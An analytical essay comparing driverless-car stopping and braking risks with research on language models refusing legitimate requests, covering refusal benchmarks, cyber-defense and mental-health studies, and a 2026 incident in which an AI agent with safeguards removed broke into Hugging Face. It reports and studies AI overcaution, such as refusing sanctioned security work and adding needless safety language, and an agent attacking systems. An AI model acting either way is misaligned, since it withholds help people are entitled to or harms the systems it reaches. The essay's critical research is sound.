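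Some driverless cars drive into fire scenes and others stop in front of fire engines, and a developer who treats these as one problem could easily make things worse. If the software becomes more likely to stop when it detects flashing lights, fewer cars will drive into fire scenes, but more may stop in front of fire engines. It is unclear from the Austin video which problem that car had. The car inches forward, which could mean that the software was trying to make room or that it had not understood the situation.

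Keeping cars away from the scene would help with both problems. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said he couldn't commit to that.

Asking a person for help doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus because a remote helper had wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary NTSB report described by the Tribune. The school district has issued 25 tickets to Waymo since August 2025. In those cases, the cars should have stopped and stayed stopped, even if impatient drivers were lined up behind them.

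### Hard braking and cars hit from behind

A driverless car can endanger the driver behind it without stopping completely. If it brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, it may cause that driver to hit it, even though it hits nothing itself.

Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-car crashes that companies reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to the California State Assembly. The Assembly took the figure from a study whose title refers to crashes at intersections, so the share may not apply to every type of road. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its robotaxis braked inappropriately hard, leading to several rear-end collisions. The agency closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software to correct the fault.

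An NHTSA investigation of Tesla found much less danger. Drivers of 2021 and 2022 Teslas had complained of "phantom braking", in which the car slowed suddenly on a clear highway while cruise control or Autopilot was on. By the time NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, it had counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, with no crashes or injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

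NHTSA concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The result is reassuring about brief, moderate braking with a driver on board, but less relevant to a robotaxi, which has nobody to press the accelerator. Most of the reports also came from people in the Teslas, who might not know if a driver behind them had swerved into another lane and hit someone there.

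In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crashes in 828 automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the mix for human drivers nationwide. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written accounts into the categories NHTSA uses for police-reported crashes, but the model's classifications tended to follow the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, data on which part of each vehicle made contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the contact data to study who hit whom.

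In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. The low ratio might mean that driverless cars are good at not hitting the car ahead, or that they brake abruptly and get hit more often, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

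Jang considers the second possibility and sees no sign of it, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. I don't find this convincing. A car that brakes hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so abrupt braking would not necessarily raise the share of stationary cars.

Jang's data do show driverless cars standing still in other kinds of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Perhaps other drivers scrape the cars while squeezing past. But a car may be stationary because it is letting out a passenger or waiting for a light, and the data don't show how many of the stops were unnecessary.

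Neither Jang's ratio nor California's 58% measures how often rear-end crashes happen per mile. A larger share of rear-end crashes doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate, because the share also rises when other crashes become rarer. Waymo's figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 are an example. The benchmark in the table is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals and shares are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

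| Crashes with a reported injury | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| Rear-end as a share of all types | 17% | 48% |

The share of crashes that are rear-end is nearly three times as high for Waymo as for human drivers, because Waymo's other crashes fell much further below the human benchmark. Its cars had about half as many rear-end crashes as the benchmark. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with a benchmark of 404.

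The 88 crashes include some in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle, so they don't show the risk to the driver behind separately. The best direct estimate of that risk comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. But this estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, which is a much clearer improvement.

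A rough calculation suggests that the benefit for the driver behind may be smaller than 40%. Human drivers would be hit from behind in about half of the 169 rear-end crashes, or 85. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind and two in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. If Waymo's 88 injury crashes split the same way, its cars were hit from behind in about 76 of them, 10% below the 85 for human drivers. The split comes from only 15 crashes, most of them without injuries, so the 10% could easily be wrong.

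Together, these figures are strong evidence against the doubled rear-end risk that Koopman and Widen imagined for a hypothetical fleet. They are weak evidence that Waymo has made the driver behind much safer. To find out whether needless braking causes the remaining crashes, researchers would need to know why each car braked.

California now requires companies to report hard braking by their self-driving cars, including the type of object that triggered it, but only for cars with a testing permit and on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less.

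### Waymo's crash record

The strongest reply to all these complaints is that Waymo's cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's summary of the results reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists, and 96% fewer crashes with injuries at intersections.

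The reductions have persisted as the fleet has grown. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 82%. There were about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with an expected 58, a reduction of 95%. Injury crashes were 93% below the benchmark for pedestrians and 86% below it for cyclists.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently. They read the accounts of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. They still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures and the crash accounts that companies file with NHTSA.

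The benefit varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

Part of the fall in injuries is due to empty seats, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside. Empty seats mean fewer people can be hurt in each crash, but robotaxis that drive around empty may add traffic and cause more crashes. Empty seats can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, who are as exposed to an empty car as to a full one.

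These results greatly weaken the idea that Waymo protects its passengers at the expense of everyone else, because pedestrians and cyclists have gained about as much as anyone. Some of the caution that annoys other drivers may explain this gain, though none of the studies separates the effect of stopping from the rest of Waymo's driving.

Blocking ambulances would cancel out the safety benefit of Waymo's cars only if it caused roughly as much harm as the 55 serious-injury crashes and nearly 800 less serious ones that the cars have avoided. The known cases have caused far less. I think Waymo's cars have very likely reduced total harm so far, even allowing for many unrecorded delays.

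### Harm outside the crash figures

The crash comparisons leave out harm in which nothing touches the robotaxi, because Waymo counts only crashes in which its own car made contact. This is sensible, since police records of human crashes work the same way. If a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo car and hit a cyclist, the comparisons would not include the crash. They would also leave out the 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco, even if a patient had died because of it.

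Nobody has a good count of these harms. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described unplanned stops by automated cars that obstructed traffic for minutes to hours. It thought the reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total. Most reports came from late at night, when few people are around to notice a stopped car, and it expected that many witnesses would not think to call 911. Austin keeps a broader log of collisions, blocked traffic and ignored police directions. The Texas Tribune found 230 entries since 2023, but it's unclear from the entries whether anyone was harmed.

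Estimating the harm from a delayed ambulance would require knowing the length of the delay, the patient's condition and roughly how the patient would have fared with a faster response. A two-minute delay could be fatal in a cardiac arrest but trivial for a broken wrist. Human drivers block ambulances too, so a fair comparison with driverless cars would also require knowing how often human drivers do so per mile.

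The crash figures are also averages over millions of mostly ordinary miles, and a fleet's worst failures may happen all at once. Koopman told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what will happen in an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and cellular service across a city while thousands of people need ambulances, and the same fault could stop hundreds of cars on the streets those ambulances need. A long record of safe driving on normal days gives very little information about that risk.

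## Tests of when language models refuse legitimate requests

A robotaxi that stops in the road gets in other people's way, and some of them report it. When a language model refuses to answer, often only the user knows, and the refusal doesn't add to the developer's count of harmful answers. To measure how often models wrongly refuse, researchers mostly choose requests they judge legitimate and send them to the models.

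### How a refusal test works

Many tests use requests that sound dangerous but aren't. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 340 of them, such as how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. They also collected 240 unsafe prompts, many of which differ from a safe one by only a few words, such as how to strangle a person. A model that refuses because of the word "strangle" alone will refuse both.

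A judge then labels each response as a full answer, a partial refusal or a full refusal. Yuan and colleagues did this by hand, but in larger tests the judge is usually another language model. Researchers use the labels to calculate two error rates, the share of safe prompts the model refuses and the share of unsafe prompts it answers. They need both because a model can bring one of the rates to zero by refusing everything or by answering everything.

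XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, used 250 handwritten safe prompts to show that models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench used 80,000 prompts and found that, among 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar trade-off among four models. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 4% of the safe prompts, fully or partly, but also refused only 81% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused 91% of the unsafe prompts and 27% of the safe ones. (The 27% comes from the paper's breakdown by type of prompt. Its text gives 57%, which doesn't match the breakdown.)

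Refusals were more common in longer conversations set in a scenario, such as a fantasy game or an ethics course. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of these prompts on average. But many of the prompts were safe only within the scenario, and after the first turn the models received just the new prompt and up to four of their own recent responses. Some refusals may have been reasonable because the model no longer had the scenario in its input.

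*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology research in May 2026. It used 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording but a different target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or organism under the strictest controls. Each model received each of the 141 prompts five times, and three judge models voted on most of the responses. Refusal rates on these identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models.

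A model that rarely refuses legitimate requests may have good judgement or no safeguards at all. To tell these apart, Weidener and colleagues added 15 prompts that any model should refuse. Eight models refused them at least 95% of the time, but three refused only once in 75 attempts.

They also scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement on the riskiest targets. But a model scores higher for refusing the riskiest prompts even though these also described legitimate research. A scientist looking for a treatment, for example, might well want a protein that binds to a toxin.

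Judge models are better at detecting refusals than at detecting whether a refusal contained anything useful. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the judge model's labels matched people's in 95% of cases on whether a model had done what the user asked, but in only 83% on whether a refusal had also given the user a substantive alternative. For somebody with an urgent problem, a useful alternative may matter more than whether the response counts as a refusal.

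Even if every request were labeled correctly, the test would not measure how much harm the refusals cause. Suppose a model refuses 5% of safe requests and 90% of unsafe ones, and one request in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses about 5,000 legitimate ones and 90 dangerous ones. Whether this does more good than harm depends partly on what happens to the people whose legitimate requests were refused. Some will find the answer elsewhere within a minute, and others may give up on something urgent. The test ends at the refusal, so it counts both outcomes as the same error.

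### Students defending a network

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,390 prompts that students had written under pressure at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this sanctioned contest, teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the prompts were legitimate. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%.

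| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With a security term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

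The rates also varied between the three models, all from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

Prompts containing security terms account for only about 37 of the 291 refusals that Campbell and colleagues recorded, so it is misleading of them to call these terms the dominant predictor of refusal. The models refused 12.2% of all prompts and 11.2% of those without security terms, which means that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts can have contained one. The models also seem to have reacted to more than single words. When the researchers tried to predict refusals, security terms and statements of authorization together did only slightly better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning did much better.

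Surprisingly, the models more often refused students who said they were authorized. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models treat such statements as a trick, because attackers make them too. Students may also have mentioned their authorization mainly when a request looked suspicious, although a follow-up experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The models refused 50% of prompts that contained both a security term and a statement of authorization, but by the same calculation that figure comes from only about ten prompts.

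The refusal counts are uncertain too. Campbell and colleagues searched the responses for set phrases and counted any response containing one as a refusal. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", so a model that correctly told a student that a file was potentially malicious would have counted as refusing. This may have inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The phrase search had marked 100 of these as refusals, but the researchers counted only 70. Their figures imply that 35 of the marked responses were not refusals and that 5 of the unmarked ones were. If those error rates held for the whole dataset, the overall refusal rate of 12.2% would hardly change, because the missed refusals would roughly balance the false ones. But the rate for system hardening would fall from 43.8% to about 31%. Prompts with security terms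 would still be refused about twice as often as prompts without them, at about 23% versus 12%.

The zero for log analysis may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the prompts. They put each prompt in the first category it matched, and log analysis came last. A question about a log that mentioned malware or a break-in would have gone into another category.

The study also can't show whether the refusals did any harm. Each conversation was a single prompt and response, so a student who asked again and got an answer ten seconds later would look the same as one who never got help. The contest gave each team a score, and Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare these scores with the teams' refusal rates, but they report no result. The study is good evidence that the 2024 models refused many legitimate requests, but it provides no evidence that this made any system less secure.

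### A refusal during a real attack

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the large amounts of real attack material it had to submit. The team then used Hugging Face's own computers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

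The refusals left the hazard in place and gave the defenders another problem to solve during the attack. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, and that security analysts generally have to go back to working by hand after a refusal. But Hugging Face has not published how long the delay was, and it says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Using its own computers also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords in-house. The measured harm from the refusals is therefore close to zero.

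Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to take over the task because running open-weight models is part of its business. A hospital with two IT staff would probably have had to read the log by hand or wait for outside help, so the same refusal could do far more damage there. Similarly, a late takeover request is more dangerous for a driver who is typing than for one who is watching the road.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and called for all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue's business is built around open models, so he has a commercial interest in this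 conclusion.

Hugging Face did not name the models that blocked its requests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported that OpenAI, when asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work, pointed to a blog post saying it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program and was helping the company improve its defenses. Anthropic did not immediately respond. OpenAI's offer should help Hugging Face in the next incident, but it leaves open whether the safeguards hinder defenders outside the program.

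The attack also supports the case for safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attacker was an OpenAI model. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for a test, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, removing the safeguards contributed to the break-in, although safeguards elsewhere slowed the response to it. In August, OpenAI responded to the incident by strengthening the safeguards on its most advanced models, according to Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

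### When attackers and defenders send the same text

The main argument for these refusals is that an attacker and a defender can send identical text, which is usually all the provider sees. Someone who asks how a piece of malware works may want to remove it or copy it. Claiming to be a defender doesn't prove that someone is one, because attackers in recent AI-assisted break-ins have made the same claim, according to AsiaOne.

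This affects which refusals count as mistakes in a benchmark. The prompt about Christmas lights is harmless on its face, so no provider has a good reason to refuse it. Campbell and colleagues knew their prompts were legitimate because they knew who had written them, but the models did not. A refusal could be wrong for every student in the contest and still follow from a sensible policy if enough attackers send the same text elsewhere.

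A model could even be right to refuse more often when the sender claims to be authorized. Suppose 1% of the people who send a certain request are attackers and the rest are defenders, and 80% of attackers but only 20% of defenders claim to be authorized. Attackers would then make up about 4% of those who claim authorization, four times their share of all senders. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. If defenders claim authorization more often than attackers do, the claim should make a refusal less likely.

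Refusing also prevents less harm if attackers can easily use another model. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent technology consultant and visiting research fellow at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting defenders while capable models remain available to attackers puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Defenders can use those other models too, as Hugging Face did, so refusing also harms them less. But a defender may not discover that a model refuses until an attack has started, whereas an attacker can choose tools weeks in advance.

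The defense is also stronger for code that breaks into a system than for advice on making a student's server more secure, which usually doesn't help an attacker. If the high refusal rate for system hardening is even roughly accurate, the 2024 models often refused requests when refusing had little benefit.

Some current models are stricter by design. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", because the same abilities help attackers and defenders. Anthropic is trying to reduce wrong refusals of requests for secure code, and it gives vetted security professionals access with fewer blocks. The 12.2% refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues measured is therefore probably too low for these models. Many refusals now come from a deliberate policy, which should be judged by whether it prevents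 more harm than it causes.

### Responses to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

The argument about identical text is much weaker when somebody tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. A model should refuse to explain methods, but a person who only describes their distress has not asked for anything dangerous.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models respond to disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The study used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a collection on self-harm, and 243 posts from X. Each model answered the posts under four conditions: with no extra information, with labels describing the post's content, with a response guide developed by clinicians, and with both the labels and the guide. A judge model then checked whether each response engaged with the person.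 A second check looked for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

With no extra information, most of the models rarely refused. The exceptions were Phi-4-mini, which refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B, which did so for 9.5% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini came next, at 3% to 7%. But faults were common even in models that engaged. On the Reddit posts, the share of responses with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64%, depending on the model.

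Adding the labels made the models more willing to engage but did not reliably make their responses safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its responses with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On the X posts, Gemma 3 27B ignored distress less often, but the share of its responses with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The inaccuracies included unreliable sources of support and advice to escalate when this was inappropriate. Suppressing refusal directly did not reliably make responses safer either.

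The clinicians' guide worked much better. It instructed the models to acknowledge what the person had said, check on their immediate safety and help them reach support. On its own, the guide significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. With both the guide and the labels, faults fell in all 24 combinations, and only 2% to 3% of responses to the Reddit posts had a fault.

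These results are strong evidence against using the refusal rate alone as a measure of safety for people in crisis. A developer who only tried to lower it could end up with a model that engages more and does more harm. The evidence that the guide would help real people is weaker, because judge models scored the responses and the study did not measure whether those responses would help anyone in distress. The guide covered much of what a list of faults is likely to check, so part of the improvement may come from following the list more closely. The posts were single messages, so the test could not show whether someone who gets a poor first response from a chatbot would explain further or stop talking to it. The posts from Reddit were also addressed to other people.

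### Safety language in therapy exercises

A model can also fail to help without appearing to refuse. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The patient describes a traumatic memory in detail, and the therapist helps them stay with it so that they learn the distress is bearable.

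In one example, a patient described a car crash. The reference response only asked how distressed the patient was, so that the patient could continue. Qwen 3.5 told the patient that they were safe in the room and suggested a breathing exercise. This interrupts the treatment and may teach the patient to avoid the memory, even though it sounds kind.

Three judge models rated how appropriate each response was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average ratings, with the number of test cases in brackets.

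| Model | Routine (12) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The 175 cases near crisis are better evidence than the steep drop in the last column, which Suhas and colleagues emphasize. That column rests on six cases, and a second table in the paper gives Sonnet 0.33 there instead of 0.72. Three of the models did clearly worse on the near-crisis cases than on the milder ones, though all four still scored at least 0.90 for acknowledging the patient's distress. A test that measured only warmth or outright refusals would not have detected this decline.

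The ratings are uncertain because no clinicians took part in the scoring and the judge models' scores differed widely. One model's average score for appropriateness was 0.52 and another's was 0.90, apparently because the second model rated the sessions as ordinary supportive conversations.

The researchers also gave the models 146 exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which the therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought. All four models did well. For 29 more exercises, the researchers took everyday problems such as housework or sleep and added a statement of distress, such as the client having thoughts of hurting themselves. GPT-OSS-20B completed 71% of these exercises, down from 92%. Sonnet completed nearly all of them, but judges flagged unnecessary safety language in 31% of its responses, up from 0.7%. Gemini and Qwen hardly changed.

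The results don't establish Suhas and colleagues' conclusion that safety training caused the same failure in both therapies. Gemini and Qwen often interrupted the exposure sessions but did well on the second set of exercises, while Sonnet showed nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers also did not compare any model before and after safety training. GPT-OSS-20B's incomplete answers, some of which broke off mid-sentence, could be due to limited ability or a technical fault.

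Some of the caution that the judges penalized may also have been right. Sonnet typically acknowledged the client's mention of self-harm, did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. Gemini and Qwen got higher marks for not addressing the self-harm. The instructions told the models to leave out crisis resources unless the danger was imminent, but a client who mentions thoughts of self-harm while discussing housework gives a therapist good reason to ask about them.

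## What people in distress report after a refusal

Automated tests stop at the refusal, so researchers have to ask people what happened next. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

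Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the survey's ratings concern seven written scenarios, not people's own experiences. Participants rated the psychological effect of the refusal in each scenario they saw from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects.

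These averages are all close to neutral, but opinions varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.70 for professionals and 1.92 for users. With so few people, the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The long-term ratings are also guesses about what would happen to a person in a story, since nobody followed real users for weeks.

The scenarios probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. The researchers searched Reddit and the news for words such as "refuse" and "guardrails", and kept 18 relevant cases out of 2,791 results. Most were bad experiences, and the researchers acknowledge that people rarely write about a refusal that went well. Because the scenarios came mostly from complaints, their near-neutral rating is, if anything, mildly favorable to refusals.

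### From expectations to aftermath

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five phases, starting before the refusal.

One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles about people talking to AI characters and hearing his friends describe wonderful conversations with it. When it refused to discuss something, his reaction was "how dare you?" Another man saw the model as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help him in an online argument. The professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the start. One of them already tells every patient that she must act if she believes they are going to kill themselves.

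An older man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, although he could have a couple when he was young. The model clearly over-refused, replying that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had only been making conversation, and he began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it.

In a harder case, a user asked where to find methamphetamine. One therapist understood why a model would disengage, but said she would ask what the person wanted the drug for. She imagined a tenant whose landlord would accept it instead of rent. Refusing to help find the drug is still right, but a refusal alone would not help the tenant deal with the landlord.

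One woman felt shame the first time she met a flat refusal, but she came to prefer flat refusals to gentle deflections because at least she knew when she had set off a safeguard. Stock phrases hidden in friendly paragraphs made her less sure of the rest of the conversation. A benchmark that scores a deflection as half a refusal would not measure this effect. Another therapist warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

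The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided it had been right to send him for help, and said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. The older man found the advice to see a doctor infantilizing because he already knew he could call one. Suggestions to take a walk outside upset a woman with a disability.

After a refusal, one user switched to Gemini, which could not go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. Another accepted that the refusal was a safety measure, but "still felt like nobody could help me". One professional pointed out that clients also get upset when a human therapist has to report their suicidal intent. The therapist can try to repair the relationship afterwards, which a chatbot may be unable to do. The hurt a refusal causes matters, but it doesn't show that refusing was the wrong decision.

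### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, proposed the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for the worst of these experiences. It refers to the psychological harm a chatbot causes by suddenly ending an emotionally charged conversation for safety reasons, especially without any transition. They call the harm secondary because it comes from the safeguard, not the original problem.

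Ni and Yang observe that people who tell a chatbot painful things and get warm replies may come to feel safe with it, and some become attached to it. If the chatbot then switches to a scripted warning, they lose that support when they most need it. They may feel rejected or ashamed, and become less willing to seek help from anyone. A therapist who stops treatment without preparing the client has abandoned them, which is an ethical violation. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist and has no professional accountability, but they think losing it can feel similar.

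The early steps in Ni and Yang's account fit what people told Tang and colleagues about shame and loss. No outcome data support the last step, from feeling rejected to being in more danger. Ni and Yang's main example is one anonymized social media post, from a user who described "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted. They present their paper as a viewpoint, call for research to test the idea, and propose a gentler design for refusals.

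Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, draws a similar comparison. Psychotherapy that ends early is associated with poorer outcomes, and an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. But Morrin adds that "none of this proves that any specific chatbot rule is harmful". People may leave therapy early because they are already doing badly, so leaving may be more a symptom of their trouble than a cause.

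Usage limits, as well as safety rules, can end a conversation abruptly. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn described in early 2025 telling Claude, "I'm in crisis, I'm suicidal, I need help right now," and getting a notice that she had reached her message limit until 1 p.m. A person in real distress might find that as hard to take as a refusal, and the limit has no safety benefit to offset the harm.

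### How therapists judged one model's replies

A chatbot can also withdraw gradually. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues brought therapists and AI safety researchers together to test for this. They wrote messages for five fictional clients, each of whom revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message. The order differed between clients so that the effect of a longer conversation would not depend on one sequence.

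The 43 participants, three of them trainees, put the messages into their own words and sent them to OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025. They checked each of the 829 replies against five criteria based on clinical practice.

| What the reply should do | How often it did |
|---|---|
| Express empathy | Nearly always |
| Encourage the person to seek support | Nearly always |
| Name a specific resource, such as a hotline | 41% |
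| Invite the person to keep talking about the problem | 14% |
| Name the risk (estimates for a first message) | 85% for past self-injury, 27% for past suicidal thoughts |

As the client revealed more, the model became more likely to name the risk but less likely to invite the client to continue, which is roughly the opposite of what a therapist would do. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% if the message came seventh, about a sixth of the chance if it came first. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking people about suicide doesn't give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

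However, a missing invitation is much milder than a refusal, because the user can keep typing. The study covered one model, which is now old, and only one person judged each reply. The clients were fictional, so the study doesn't show whether a real person would have noticed the change or stopped talking because of it.

Therapists also object when chatbots keep talking instead of referring people. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, they criticized chatbots for failing to connect a suicidal user to crisis resources, not being directive enough and not assessing the risk properly. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific phone number.

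Human helpers often offer both conversation and a referral. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* reports that moderators on a support platform shared crisis resources an average of 245 seconds after their last assessment question, mostly because they kept talking with the person first. The researchers did not examine how those users felt after the referral, so it is unknown whether the extra four minutes helped.

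### The hotline referral as a handoff

An automated car's takeover request goes to a driver who is already in the seat, but when a chatbot gives a hotline number to someone in distress, nobody takes over unless that person calls.

No published study appears to have measured how often people contact a hotline after a language model refers them to one. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues at the US service Crisis Text Line write in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) that no research has examined whether young people use the resources chatbots recommend. Chatbot companies could count clicks on hotline links, but outside researchers have no access to those data.

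The closest evidence comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

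But only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts, so many may not have needed a crisis line. Sixty percent took another useful step, such as trying a coping exercise (22%), seeking professional care (20%) or talking to a friend or relative (18%). Most respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, so these figures reflect helpful conversations more than refusals.

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a direct count. ResourceBot follows fixed rules and is not a language model. For two weeks, it appeared on participants' phones when they rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. It offered crisis services, asked what put the person off using them and tried to answer the objection.

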